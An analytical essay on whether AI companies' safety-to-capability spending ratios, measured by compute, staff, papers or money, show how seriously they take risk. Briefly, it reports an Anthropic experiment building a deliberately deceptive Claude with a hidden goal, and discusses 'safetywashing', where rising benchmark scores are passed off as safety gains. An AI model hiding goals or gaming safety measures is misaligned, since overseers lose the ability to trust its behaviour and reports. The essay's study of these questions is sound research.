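# Safety-to-capability spending ratios as evidence of how seriously an industry takes risk

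## The argument from spending ratios to attitudes

Many people judge how seriously AI companies take the dangers of their products by comparing what they spend on safety with what they spend on making the products more powerful. They treat a low ratio as a sign that the companies do not mean what they say about risk. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column published in Mint in March 2026, is a typical example. The columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, four leading developers, for figures on their staff. When they declined, Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, a little over 3 percent. The columnist concluded that however much the firms advertise their concern,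 "the real measure comes from where they put their money". Three of the four companies replied that the count was too low, but still gave no figures of their own.

This is an inference from money to attitude, and it depends on several assumptions that people who use it rarely spell out.

### The basic concepts

AI companies need compute, the computing power of very large stocks of specialised chips, which they measure in chip-hours or in money. The economist Gan (2026) separates three uses for it in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods of building them. Safety research is meant to make those models less likely to cause harm. The remaining compute runs models that answer questions, write code and do other paid work for customers. All three uses draw on the same chips, so an hour of compute that goes to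 safety research neither advances the next model nor earns revenue. Companies also pay staff, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists separately from compute where it has the data.

The safety-to-capability ratio is the amount spent on safety divided by the amount spent on capability. The safety share is the amount spent on safety divided by some stated total. The two are easy to confuse. In Gan's model of a typical lab, capability research takes 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. The same lab therefore has a safety-to-capability ratio of 1 to 10 and a safety share of either 5 percent of all compute or about 9 percent of research compute (5 divided by 55). *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the similar phrase "safety-capabilities ratio" for the balance between a piece of research's effects on safety and its effects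 on general capability, rather than for spending.

Spending ratios and shares are averages that relate total spending to a base. Someone deciding where to send extra money needs the marginal figure, meaning how much risk the next dollar would remove, and a ratio of totals doesn't show that. For example, a firm might spend only 2 percent of its research budget on safety but have already fixed every problem that anyone knows how to fix, so another dollar would remove almost no risk. Another firm might spend 20 percent and still have many useful experiments waiting for chips, so another dollar there would remove much more.

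A spending ratio is also a measure of inputs to safety (money, staff, chips), not of outcomes such as accidents, deaths or security breaches. With most products, investigators can count the outcomes. The AI risks that worry people most, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, have no track record to count, which is probably the main reason the debate relies so heavily on inputs.

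### Who uses such ratios, and for what

The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety and ethical use. It appeared in October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the founders of modern AI, and their co-authors included the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Mukherjee, in *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, counted three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate in the whole group.

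Bengio and colleagues argue that safety needs more spending because problems such as honesty, oversight and the detection of dangerous abilities need their own research. Developers can advance capability by training bigger models on more compute, but that will probably not solve these problems. They add that few people have worked on many of them, so more work may well make progress, which is a sensible argument for spending more at the margin. As evidence of neglect, they cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. However, they do not derive the figure of a third from any of this. The figure is also a little ambiguous, because they describe a third of the budget as comparable to what firms spend on capability. That is true if another third goes to neither purpose, but if capability research takes everything else, the safety-to-capability ratio is 1 to 2.

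Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a higher ratio, up to one to one, according to *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* (Hemmadi, 2023). In a 2024 BNN Bloomberg interview, *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, Hinton suggested a share of computing resources instead, 20 to 30 percent, for studying how AI might escape human control. He doubted that any firm would set aside that much on its own, but thought firms might not object "if all of them had to do it".

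Donors use ratios to find neglected causes. Tom Barnes, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, estimated that the world spends $250 on making AI more capable for every dollar it spends on making AI safe. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*, he said he based this on the roughly $25 billion that went into building generative AI and the about $100 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2023. The estimate omits the companies' own safety spending. When the host asked about that, Barnes said it was unclear how much they spend and that even the line between safety and capability was controversial, but he guessed that the ratio was perhaps 100 to 1.

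More recently, the companies themselves have begun to publish such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the division of compute as one of three measures the public could use to follow AI development, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the figure for one week. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) would use such disclosures to verify that companies have slowed down. In its illustration, capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. Used this way, the share measures the pace of development, regardless of how anyone at the company feels about risk.

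### The figure of 10,000 to 1

People credit Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, with the claim that investment in AI capability exceeds investment in safety by 10,000 to 1. EA Crux Project's online reference page, *Safety Research & Resources*, attributes the ratio to him but names no talk or paper, and his original statement of it has not been found. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he prepared for a US Senate forum, does not include the ratio. It makes the much milder comparison that eight organisations had raised $20 billion to develop human-level AI in the first three months of 2023, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation for the same period. At a United Nations event in 2024, which ITU's *AI Governance Day* summarises, Russell called the resources of academia and government a drop in the bucket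 and urged the private sector to do more safety research.

The 10,000-to-1 figure very likely compares private spending on capability with public spending on safety. EA Crux Project lists it directly above another comparison, in which companies spend more than $100 billion on building human-level AI and the public sector spends about $10 million on safety research. Dividing the first amount by the second gives 10,000. If this is how the figure was calculated, it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, so it can't show how they divide their budgets.

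The ratio can also change greatly without any change in attitudes to risk, because it depends on which spending is counted. EA Crux Project elsewhere puts government safety programmes at about $160 million, which would lower the ratio to roughly 600 to 1, and all safety funding worldwide at $250 to $400 million, which would lower it to between 250 and 400 to 1. On the capability side, analysts expected capital spending on AI in the United States alone to pass $600 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Dividing that by the same $10 million gives a ratio of more than 60,000 to 1.

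### What "taking risk seriously" can mean

Suppose that the numbers were sound. It would still be unclear what they are evidence of, because people use the phrase "taking risk seriously" for at least four different things: believing that the risk is large, being willing to give something up to reduce it, having sound safety practices, and achieving low harm. A firm can have any of these without the others. (Strictly speaking a firm believes nothing, and the beliefs in question are those of the people who set its budget.)

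The heads of the leading AI companies seem to believe in the risk but sacrifice very little to reduce it. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman recounts a mid-2026 conversation with Russell about why several of them keep racing although they privately think the odds of catastrophe are real. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they would stop if everyone else did. This could be unwillingness to sacrifice more, or willingness to do so on a condition that no single company can meet. An outsider who sees only the budget cannot tell which it is.

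Economists tend to judge how seriously people take a risk by what they would give up to avoid it. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Charles Jones measures how much a danger matters to a society by what it would pay to avoid a given chance of death. But sacrifices do not always show up as safety spending. Hinton told BNN Bloomberg that Google, where he used to work, was not doing much safety work when it led the field, but kept its chatbots from the public because it feared for its reputation. Google's safety-to-capability ratio in those years would have looked poor, even though the company gave up a head start in the market and spared the public whatever harm those chatbots might have done.

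Sound safety practices are distinct from both belief and sacrifice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded companies in six domains, including risk assessment and governance, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Some of the most important practices cost little. For example, a rule that lets a safety team block a release may prevent more harm than a large research group whose findings no one has to read. A developer can also cause little harm without belief, sacrifice or sound practice, through luck or because its models are too weak to do much damage.

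A firm may also spend little on safety because its leaders honestly think the risk is small. Yann LeCun, another of the field's founders, rejected the 2023 proposals because he thought current AI risks did not call for such urgent measures, VentureBeat reported. If LeCun ran a company with a tiny safety budget, the budget would reflect his view of the risk rather than hypocrisy, though critics could still argue that his view was wrong.

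### The four premises

With these distinctions in hand, the argument from spending to seriousness can take an explicit form.

Premise 1: Observers can tell spending on safety apart from spending on capability, and can count both.

Premise 2: A firm that cares more about risk spends a larger share on safety.

Premise 3: A larger safety share means less harm.

Premise 4: Shares are comparable between firms and between industries.

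Conclusion: A firm or industry with a low safety share does not take risk seriously, and its products are more dangerous as a result.

Not everyone who cites a ratio needs all four premises. A columnist who wants to show that a company spends less on safety than its statements imply doesn't need Premise 3, because the company can be hypocritical even if the extra money would have achieved nothing. A government that wants to impose a minimum share for safety needs Premise 3 most, and doesn't need to consider how executives feel. Premise 4 matters when someone ranks companies or, like the columnist in Mint, compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation and pharmaceuticals.

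Premise 1 is doubtful. Gan says that the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. The standard example, which the host of the Future of Life Institute Podcast put to Barnes, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers conceived it as a safety technique, but it also made models more useful and easier to sell. Anthropic made a similar point in reply to the Glass.ai count, saying that safety runs through all its key teams.

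Premise 2 goes from caring to spending, but the argument needs to go from low spending to not caring. That step works only if little else affects the share spent on safety. The share could also depend on how large the risk is, how much risk a unit of safety spending removes, what rivals are doing, and how fast the rest of the budget is growing. If a firm's capability budget doubles while its safety budget stays the same, its safety-to-capability ratio halves even though it hasn't cut any safety work.

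Uneven records weaken premise 4. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* sorts the research output of three labs by topic and compares the share devoted to safety at each, but it warns that Google DeepMind's index of papers is not the same kind of list as the posts on the other two companies' websites.

### The case for the ratio

The ratio is still useful evidence, because some safety work cannot happen without resources. Hinton wants many experiments on systems slightly less intelligent than people, while people can still stay in control, and such experiments use the same chips as other AI work. If Bengio and colleagues are right that these problems need dedicated research, a very low safety share can show that a company is not doing the work, whatever its leaders believe, though a high share does not guarantee that it is.

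Budgets are also harder to fake than statements, since no observation could refute a company's claim that safety is a top priority. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, for research on controlling superhuman AI. Within a year it had dissolved the team in charge of that research, and critics have criticized the company over the promise ever since. Companies could still misreport their spending. Dean and Larsen, who propose that companies log the chip-hours of every workload, think that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic scheme, but that extra auditing could hold the error to around 6 percent.

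The gaps are also so large that they would remain even if the estimates were far off. The Glass.ai count is rough and probably errs in both directions, since it misses some staff and includes temporary fellows and people who report software bugs for a reward. But even if it missed two out of every three safety workers, the true share would be about 10 percent, still a small minority. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* makes a bolder claim of the same type about society as a whole. Using Jones's reasoning, it puts the shortfall in safety spending at more than three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. If that estimate were ten times too high, safety spending would still be too low by a factor of 100.

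This last defence works against errors of counting but is much weaker against doubts about what to count. Barnes's ratio of 250 to 1 makes safety about 0.4 percent of the total, yet in the same conversation he guessed that 10 to 20 percent of the staff at Google DeepMind work on safety. These figures differ by a factor of 25 to 50, but both could be right, because the first compares charitable gifts with an industry's investment and the second is a share of one lab's workforce.

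## What is counted and what it is divided by

People measure safety work by compute, staff, publications or money. They then divide it by capability research alone, all R&D, all of a company's compute, its revenue, or its capital spending on chips and data centres. These choices can change the ratio for the same company in the same week by a factor of three or more, even if everyone agrees on which projects count as safety.

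### Compute

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI R&D during the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives three examples of such work: alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation (testing what a model can and will do). Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

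Anthropic also gave a safety share of 12 percent, but of a smaller total, the compute used for AI-driven R&D, meaning research that its Claude models carry out themselves. Soni and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* both describe the figure this way. EconoTimes misreported it as AI-driven R&D's share of all R&D compute, which would measure automation rather than safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, but the figures cover only R&D compute and count safety research in general.

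If AI-driven research is part of the R&D total, the two figures also imply that it used at most about half of R&D compute, because 12 percent of half is 6 percent of the whole. If it used a quarter, safety would have taken only 4 percent of the remaining R&D compute. Safety therefore got a larger share of compute where Claude was doing the research than where it wasn't, possibly because the largest training runs fall outside the AI-driven part.

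One week is a short period for this measurement. A lab that starts a big training run on a Monday will report a lower safety share for that week, even if its safety researchers do the same work as the week before. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would let readers average out such swings. Anthropic intends to publish its measures regularly and to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor them from inside the company.

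Chip-hours are also hard to compare because chips differ in speed. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Dean and Larsen would convert all chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose a company skipped this step and gave its safety researchers 10 percent of its chip-hours, all on old chips that run at half the speed of the others. It could report a safety share of 10 percent, although those researchers would have only a little over 5 percent of its computing power.

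Anthropic's stated reason for using compute is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is a good reason to use it for checking whether companies have slowed down, but a weaker reason to use it for measuring how much effort goes into safety, since the input that is easiest to verify may not be the one that matters most.

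Business Today reports that Anthropic accepts that compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A lot of safety work uses far fewer chips per person than training a large model does. For example, ten researchers might spend three months reading records of a model's behaviour, designing tests for deception and arguing over whether a release is safe. Their salaries would add up to a large sum, but they would use very few chip-hours, so doubling the team would hardly change the company's safety share of compute. A safety team could even lower that share by finding a way to run the same experiments on half the chips.

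### Staff

Headcounts capture that kind of work better. The best known is still Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concluded from it that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems. This is a conclusion about spending drawn from a count of people, without any spending figures. If a company spends billions on chips, any group of employees will account for a smaller share of its budget than of its workforce, unless the group uses a lot of chips itself.

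The denominator of 11,000 is all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, who do neither safety nor capability research. If half of the 11,000 worked in research and engineering, and all 373 safety workers were in that half, safety workers would make up nearly 7 percent of technical staff, compared with a little over 3 percent of all employees. Neither percentage shows how senior the safety staff are, how much compute they can use, or how many engineers elsewhere in the company spend a day a week on safety.

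If safety work needs people more than chips, its share of staff should be higher than its share of compute. The published figures show the opposite, about 3 percent of staff and about 6 percent of compute, but they don't refute the idea because they cover different things. The staff figure covers all employees at four companies, while the compute figure covers only research at one of them, Anthropic. Anthropic may well have a higher safety share than the other three on any measure. Testing the idea would require both figures for the same company, both as shares of its research total.

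Headcounts are also becoming a worse guide to how much work gets done. Soni reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and that by the company's measure Claude led 26 percent of its R&D work, up from 1 percent in March. Headcounts based on LinkedIn leave these agents out. A company could therefore keep its safety share of staff constant while assigning nearly all its agents to capability research. That change would show up in compute use but not in a headcount, because the agents run on chips.

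### Publications

Outsiders can count publications without the companies' help, which is probably why papers were an early measure of the field. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, searched the records of 260 million scholarly articles and found that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research. Of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, 5 percent were about safety, compared with 1 percent for China. The researchers defined safety broadly, to include more than threats to human survival, so the share for the most extreme risks must be smaller.

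Yet the number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. This growth isn't visible from the share alone, because a field can grow very fast and remain a small part of a larger field that is also growing. The Georgetown count has another weakness as evidence about companies. It did not include OpenAI as a major contributor to AI research, although OpenAI was a major AI company at the time, because OpenAI released much of its work as products and blog posts rather than academic papers.

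*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) deals with this problem by counting the companies' own publications: 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. One of Google's Gemini models used the titles to estimate the probability that each item was about safety, capability or something else. The author then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. That share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

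These trends are suggestive at best. The classification used only titles, and an item with a 45 percent chance of being about safety was rounded down to zero, so a lab that did a lot of mixed work could appear to do no safety work. The author also concedes that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the people who build its products have become more vocal. Counting publications also gives a short post the same weight as a two-year project and misses work that a company chooses not to publish.

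### Money

Money would be the natural unit for this ratio, because it is the only one that can add a researcher's salary to the cost of the chips the researcher uses, but companies don't usually report what they spend on safety. Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's three main costs as running Claude for paying customers, R&D, and sales and marketing, with no separate heading for safety research.

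Company accounts can show how much the choice between counting staff and counting compute matters. Two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed finances when they went public in January 2026. From these, Epoch AI found that Minimax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of the year. Suppose a lab, like Minimax, spends about $3 on compute for every $1 on staff, all its staff work on research, and safety gets 6 percent of the research compute and 18 percent of the staff. Out of every $4 the lab spends, safety would then receive 18 cents' worth of compute and 18 cents' worth of salaries. That is 9 percent of research spending, compared with 6 percent if only compute is counted. Including staff changes the total fairly little, even for a very well-staffed safety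 programme, because compute is such a large part of the budget.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, which it could not separate. It calls the estimates somewhat speculative because they rely on press reports of the company's projections. They seem to have held up well. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report on the company's draft prospectus. That is not far above the $6.8 billion total of Epoch AI's two compute figures.

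### Revenue, capital spending and other totals

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. Tom's Hardware used the filing to break down the company's compute spending in the first half of the year. Of the $8.95 billion total, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. Revenue was $16.29 billion.

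If the 6 percent from July applied to the whole half-year, safety would have used about $360 million of compute, which is 6 percent of research compute, 4 percent of all compute and 2.2 percent of revenue. The estimate is rough because the July week falls just after the period the accounts cover, and Anthropic may not define R&D as Tom's Hardware did. But all three percentages describe the same $360 million, so someone could make the company look careless or careful by choosing which one to report.

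Revenue is a particularly bad denominator for tracking a fast-growing company's safety spending over time. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion and spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. If safety had taken 6 percent of that compute, it would have cost $72 million, or 6.2 percent of revenue. A year later, at the same 6 percent share of compute, safety spending would have risen fivefold, but its share of revenue would have fallen to about a third of what it was because revenue had grown fourteenfold. Revenue is still somewhat useful as a denominator because it gives some idea of what a company can afford. A critic could fairly ask why so little of the new revenue went to safety, but that is a different criticism from saying the company cut its safety spending.

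Capital spending is also a misleading denominator, because the company that owns a data centre records the cost of building it, even if other companies use it. Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity, and Asianet Newsable puts its non-cancellable cloud agreements at roughly $450 billion over seven to ten years. Dividing Anthropic's safety spending by its own capital spending would therefore make it look good. The same ratio would make Google look bad, since it builds data centres for its own research, its other products and customers such as Anthropic.

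Dividing by Anthropic's spending commitments instead would compare today's safety work with chips that mostly have not arrived, some of which safety researchers will use when they do. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. Safety compute of $360 million per half-year, or $720 million a year, would be 0.7 percent of that. Critics who divide national capital spending by public safety grants get ratios of tens of thousands to one, which have the same defect.

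Total costs can also mislead if they include accounting losses that aren't spending. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of it came from changes in the paper value of convertible notes and other financing, Asianet Newsable reports. Epoch AI leaves such changes out of its totals. This is surely right for measuring safety's share of spending, because otherwise a company's share could fall sharply just because its valuation rose.

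### One company, several percentages

The denominator could still be capability research, all R&D or all compute. Dean and Larsen give an example disclosure for an invented company that accounts for all of its compute. Capability R&D takes 64 percent and other R&D takes 4 percent. Another 4 percent runs safeguard classifiers, which are programs that check for misuse. Serving customers takes 19 percent, plus a further 2 percent for customer use that the company later feeds back into training. The last 7 percent is idle because of breakdowns, spare machines and new equipment that is not yet in use.

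Treat the other R&D as safety research for the moment. The company could then truthfully publish any of the following figures.

| What counts as safety | What it is divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Safety research (4) | Compute in use (93) | 4.3% |
| Safety research (4) | All R&D compute (68) | 5.9% |
| Safety research (4) | Capability R&D (64) | 6.3% |
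| Safety research and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers (8) | Capability R&D (64) | 12.5% |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, mostly because of whether the classifiers are counted. One reason to include them is that they prevent harm, perhaps more directly than research does. A reason to exclude them is that their cost grows with the number of customers, so a company that counted them could report more safety spending whenever its sales rose, without learning anything new about how to control its models.

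Calling the 4 percent safety research is also a simplification. Dean and Larsen define it as R&D that does little to advance capability, which could include projects unrelated to safety. They also count any work that helps capability as capability work, even if it helps safety too, while Anthropic says it did this with work that served both equally. The 4 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent therefore don't measure quite the same thing, and Anthropic's figure would probably be lower under Dean and Larsen's stricter rule.

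Suppose the company moves 5 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety research. The safety share of all compute rises from 4 to 9 percent, while the safety-to-capability ratio rises from about 6 percent (4/64) to about 15 percent (9/59). The ratio rises by more partly because the 5 points added to its numerator are also subtracted from its denominator. If the company had taken the compute from serving customers instead, the denominator would have stayed at 64 and the ratio would have reached only about 14 percent.

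At this scale, most of the increase in the ratio comes from the larger numerator, but the shrinking denominator matters more as the transfers get larger. If safety's share of research compute is *s*, and everything else in research is capability, the safety-to-capability ratio is *s*/(1 − *s*). A 6 percent share gives a ratio of 6.4 percent, which is nearly the same, but a 50 percent share gives a ratio of 100 percent. In Dean and Larsen's example, a transfer of 30 points would leave safety and capability with 34 points each. Someone could describe that as safety taking half of research, a third of all compute, or as much as capability, and these would sound like different levels of commitment.

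The ratio can also rise without any extra spending on safety. Dean and Larsen propose cutting capability research from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent and sending much of the freed compute to customers. The 66 percent is their figure when they include the customer use that feeds back into training. If safety research stayed at 4 percent of all compute, the safety-to-capability ratio would rise from about 6 percent to 20 percent.

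## Which work counts as safety

The calculations so far depend on work already being sorted into safety and capability. Much of what AI companies do makes a system both safer and more capable, so the cost of this dual-purpose work has no single correct label. How much this matters for premise 1 depends on how common such work is and who classifies it.

### Six hard cases

Training on human feedback is the standard example of work that serves both safety and usefulness. People compare a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which ones they prefer, and that model scores the first model's answers during further training. The method can teach a model to refuse to help with a crime, and it also turns a program that only continues text into a useful assistant. Sorting the individual ratings would not separate safety from usefulness, because a rater may prefer an answer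 for being both correct and harmless. People also tend to prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy them pushes it to become smarter. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the usual arguments against treating such training as safety work.

Interpretability research could show that a model is concealing something from its users, but it could also help engineers find and fix the reason a model keeps failing at a task. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, suggests that predictability and interpretability may be the last hurdles to much more powerful AI, and that overcoming them would also make AI much safer. For now, most interpretability spending can reasonably count as safety, since developers have made models far more capable without understanding them well. That could change once companies start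 using the findings to guide training.

Tests for dangerous capabilities check, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They prevent no harm by themselves, but a company can use them to decide when it needs stronger protections. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that Anthropic's 2025 policy called for new security measures if a model could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical and biological weapons, and for a similar response if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The weapons test does little for the product, but a company that hopes to automate its own research would want to run the automation test anyway, because it measures progress towards that goal.

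Misuse classifiers are easier to distinguish from capability work because they don't make the underlying model smarter. They do have commercial value, because a good classifier may let a company sell a model that it would otherwise have to hold back. Reducing the classifier's false alarms also improves the product for honest customers.

Information security keeps thieves from taking a model and using it without its safeguards. NBC DFW reports that Anthropic set up an in-house security team and said it would sweep its offices for surveillance devices. None of this makes a model more capable, but any company with secrets worth billions of dollars would guard them, even if its managers thought AI was harmless. An analyst could count the whole security budget as safety, or only the part beyond what such a company would spend. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026)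 puts safety and security research under one heading. It also points out that an AI system that finds software vulnerabilities can help both defenders and attackers, so even research clearly meant to protect may have a dangerous use.

Reliability work is probably the hardest to classify as safety or capability. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from 2025, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that extra compute alone would make AI agents reliable. Developers therefore had a strong commercial reason to work on the problem, whatever they thought about risk. A more reliable agent deletes fewer files by accident, and its owner can trust it with more valuable work. Whether this makes the world safer is unclear because, as Ren and colleagues note, more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do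 more harm if used maliciously.

### Purpose, effect and team

An analyst can classify a project by its purpose (why the company started it), its effect (what it changed), or the team that did it, and these can give three different answers. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes customers' files, and the company's product team spends two months training it to check before taking any step it can't undo. Managers ordered the project to prevent harm, so by purpose it is safety work. The agent also finishes more tasks because it now catches its own mistakes, so by effect the project is both safety and capability work. The product team belongs to the part of the company that builds capability, so by team both months count as capability work.

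Labels by team are the easiest to produce, and a headcount of safety staff uses them almost by definition. They can err in both directions, missing the product team's two months but including everything the safety team does, whether or not it helps. Ren and colleagues use the term "safety by association" for people's tendency to accept research from safety teams or famous safety researchers as safety research, even when it would pass for an ordinary capability paper under other names.

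Labeling work by its purpose can correct for this, but only if the company reports its motives honestly and has only one main motive. Few outsiders could check either condition. The same test can also seem to serve different purposes depending on who uses it. GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was meant to help researchers learn how to supervise AI systems that know more than people do. Today developers commonly use it to show how much their models know.

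Effects are closer to what people care about when they ask whether a company is reducing risk, but nobody may know the effect when the company records the spending. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes how the researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic set out in 2023 to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, with the hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to see whether standard training would remove the deception. The project made AI less safe if one looks only at the model it was meant to produce. Its value lay in what the team would learn, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned that ordinary training might eliminate simple deception anyway.

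Tan (2026) suspects that AI companies hold alignment research they can't publish because it reveals too much about post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a finished product. This is a guess, but a plausible one. If it is right, outsiders who count publications miss some safety work because it is dual-purpose.

### Can tests measure the effect?

Ren and colleagues tried to settle such arguments with data. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, as each model's capability score.

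Ren and colleagues then checked whether the models that scored well on capability also scored well on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or resistance to misuse. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. A value of +1 means both tests rank the models in the same order, −1 means the order is reversed, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The general ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and the researchers treated anything below 0.40 as low. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

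| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | +0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | +0.79 |
| Answering very hard science questions | GPQA | +0.78 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | +0.33 |
| Resisting prompts people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
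| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability. A developer could improve its score on these just by training a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. They don't think it requires bad faith, since researchers may not know that a benchmark mostly measures general ability.

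Their example of calibration shows how this can happen. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the sum of two terms, where *C* is the model's stated confidence and *P* is how often it is right at that confidence:

average of (*P* − *C*)² + average of *P*(1 − *P*)

The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, while the second depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose one model is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time, and another is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Since lower is better, the more accurate model appears much better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with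 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone. A team that improved the Brier score might therefore have done capability work, safety work or both.

The correlations are limited evidence about which work should be labeled safety, because they compare finished models, not projects, and so can't show what caused a score to rise. If the companies that train the largest models also do the most safety training, safety scores will rise with capability even if the safety training caused the entire increase. As Ren and colleagues say, a low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything useful. Still, their result is a good reason to doubt a company that points to rising safety scores as proof of what its safety budget achieved.

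Studies of newer models have found a less stable relation between safety scores and capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge scores and a broad test of knowledge was 0.71 when the score averaged performance on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it counted just how often a model correctly recognised safe records. Under the benchmark's official score, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of 21 real models.

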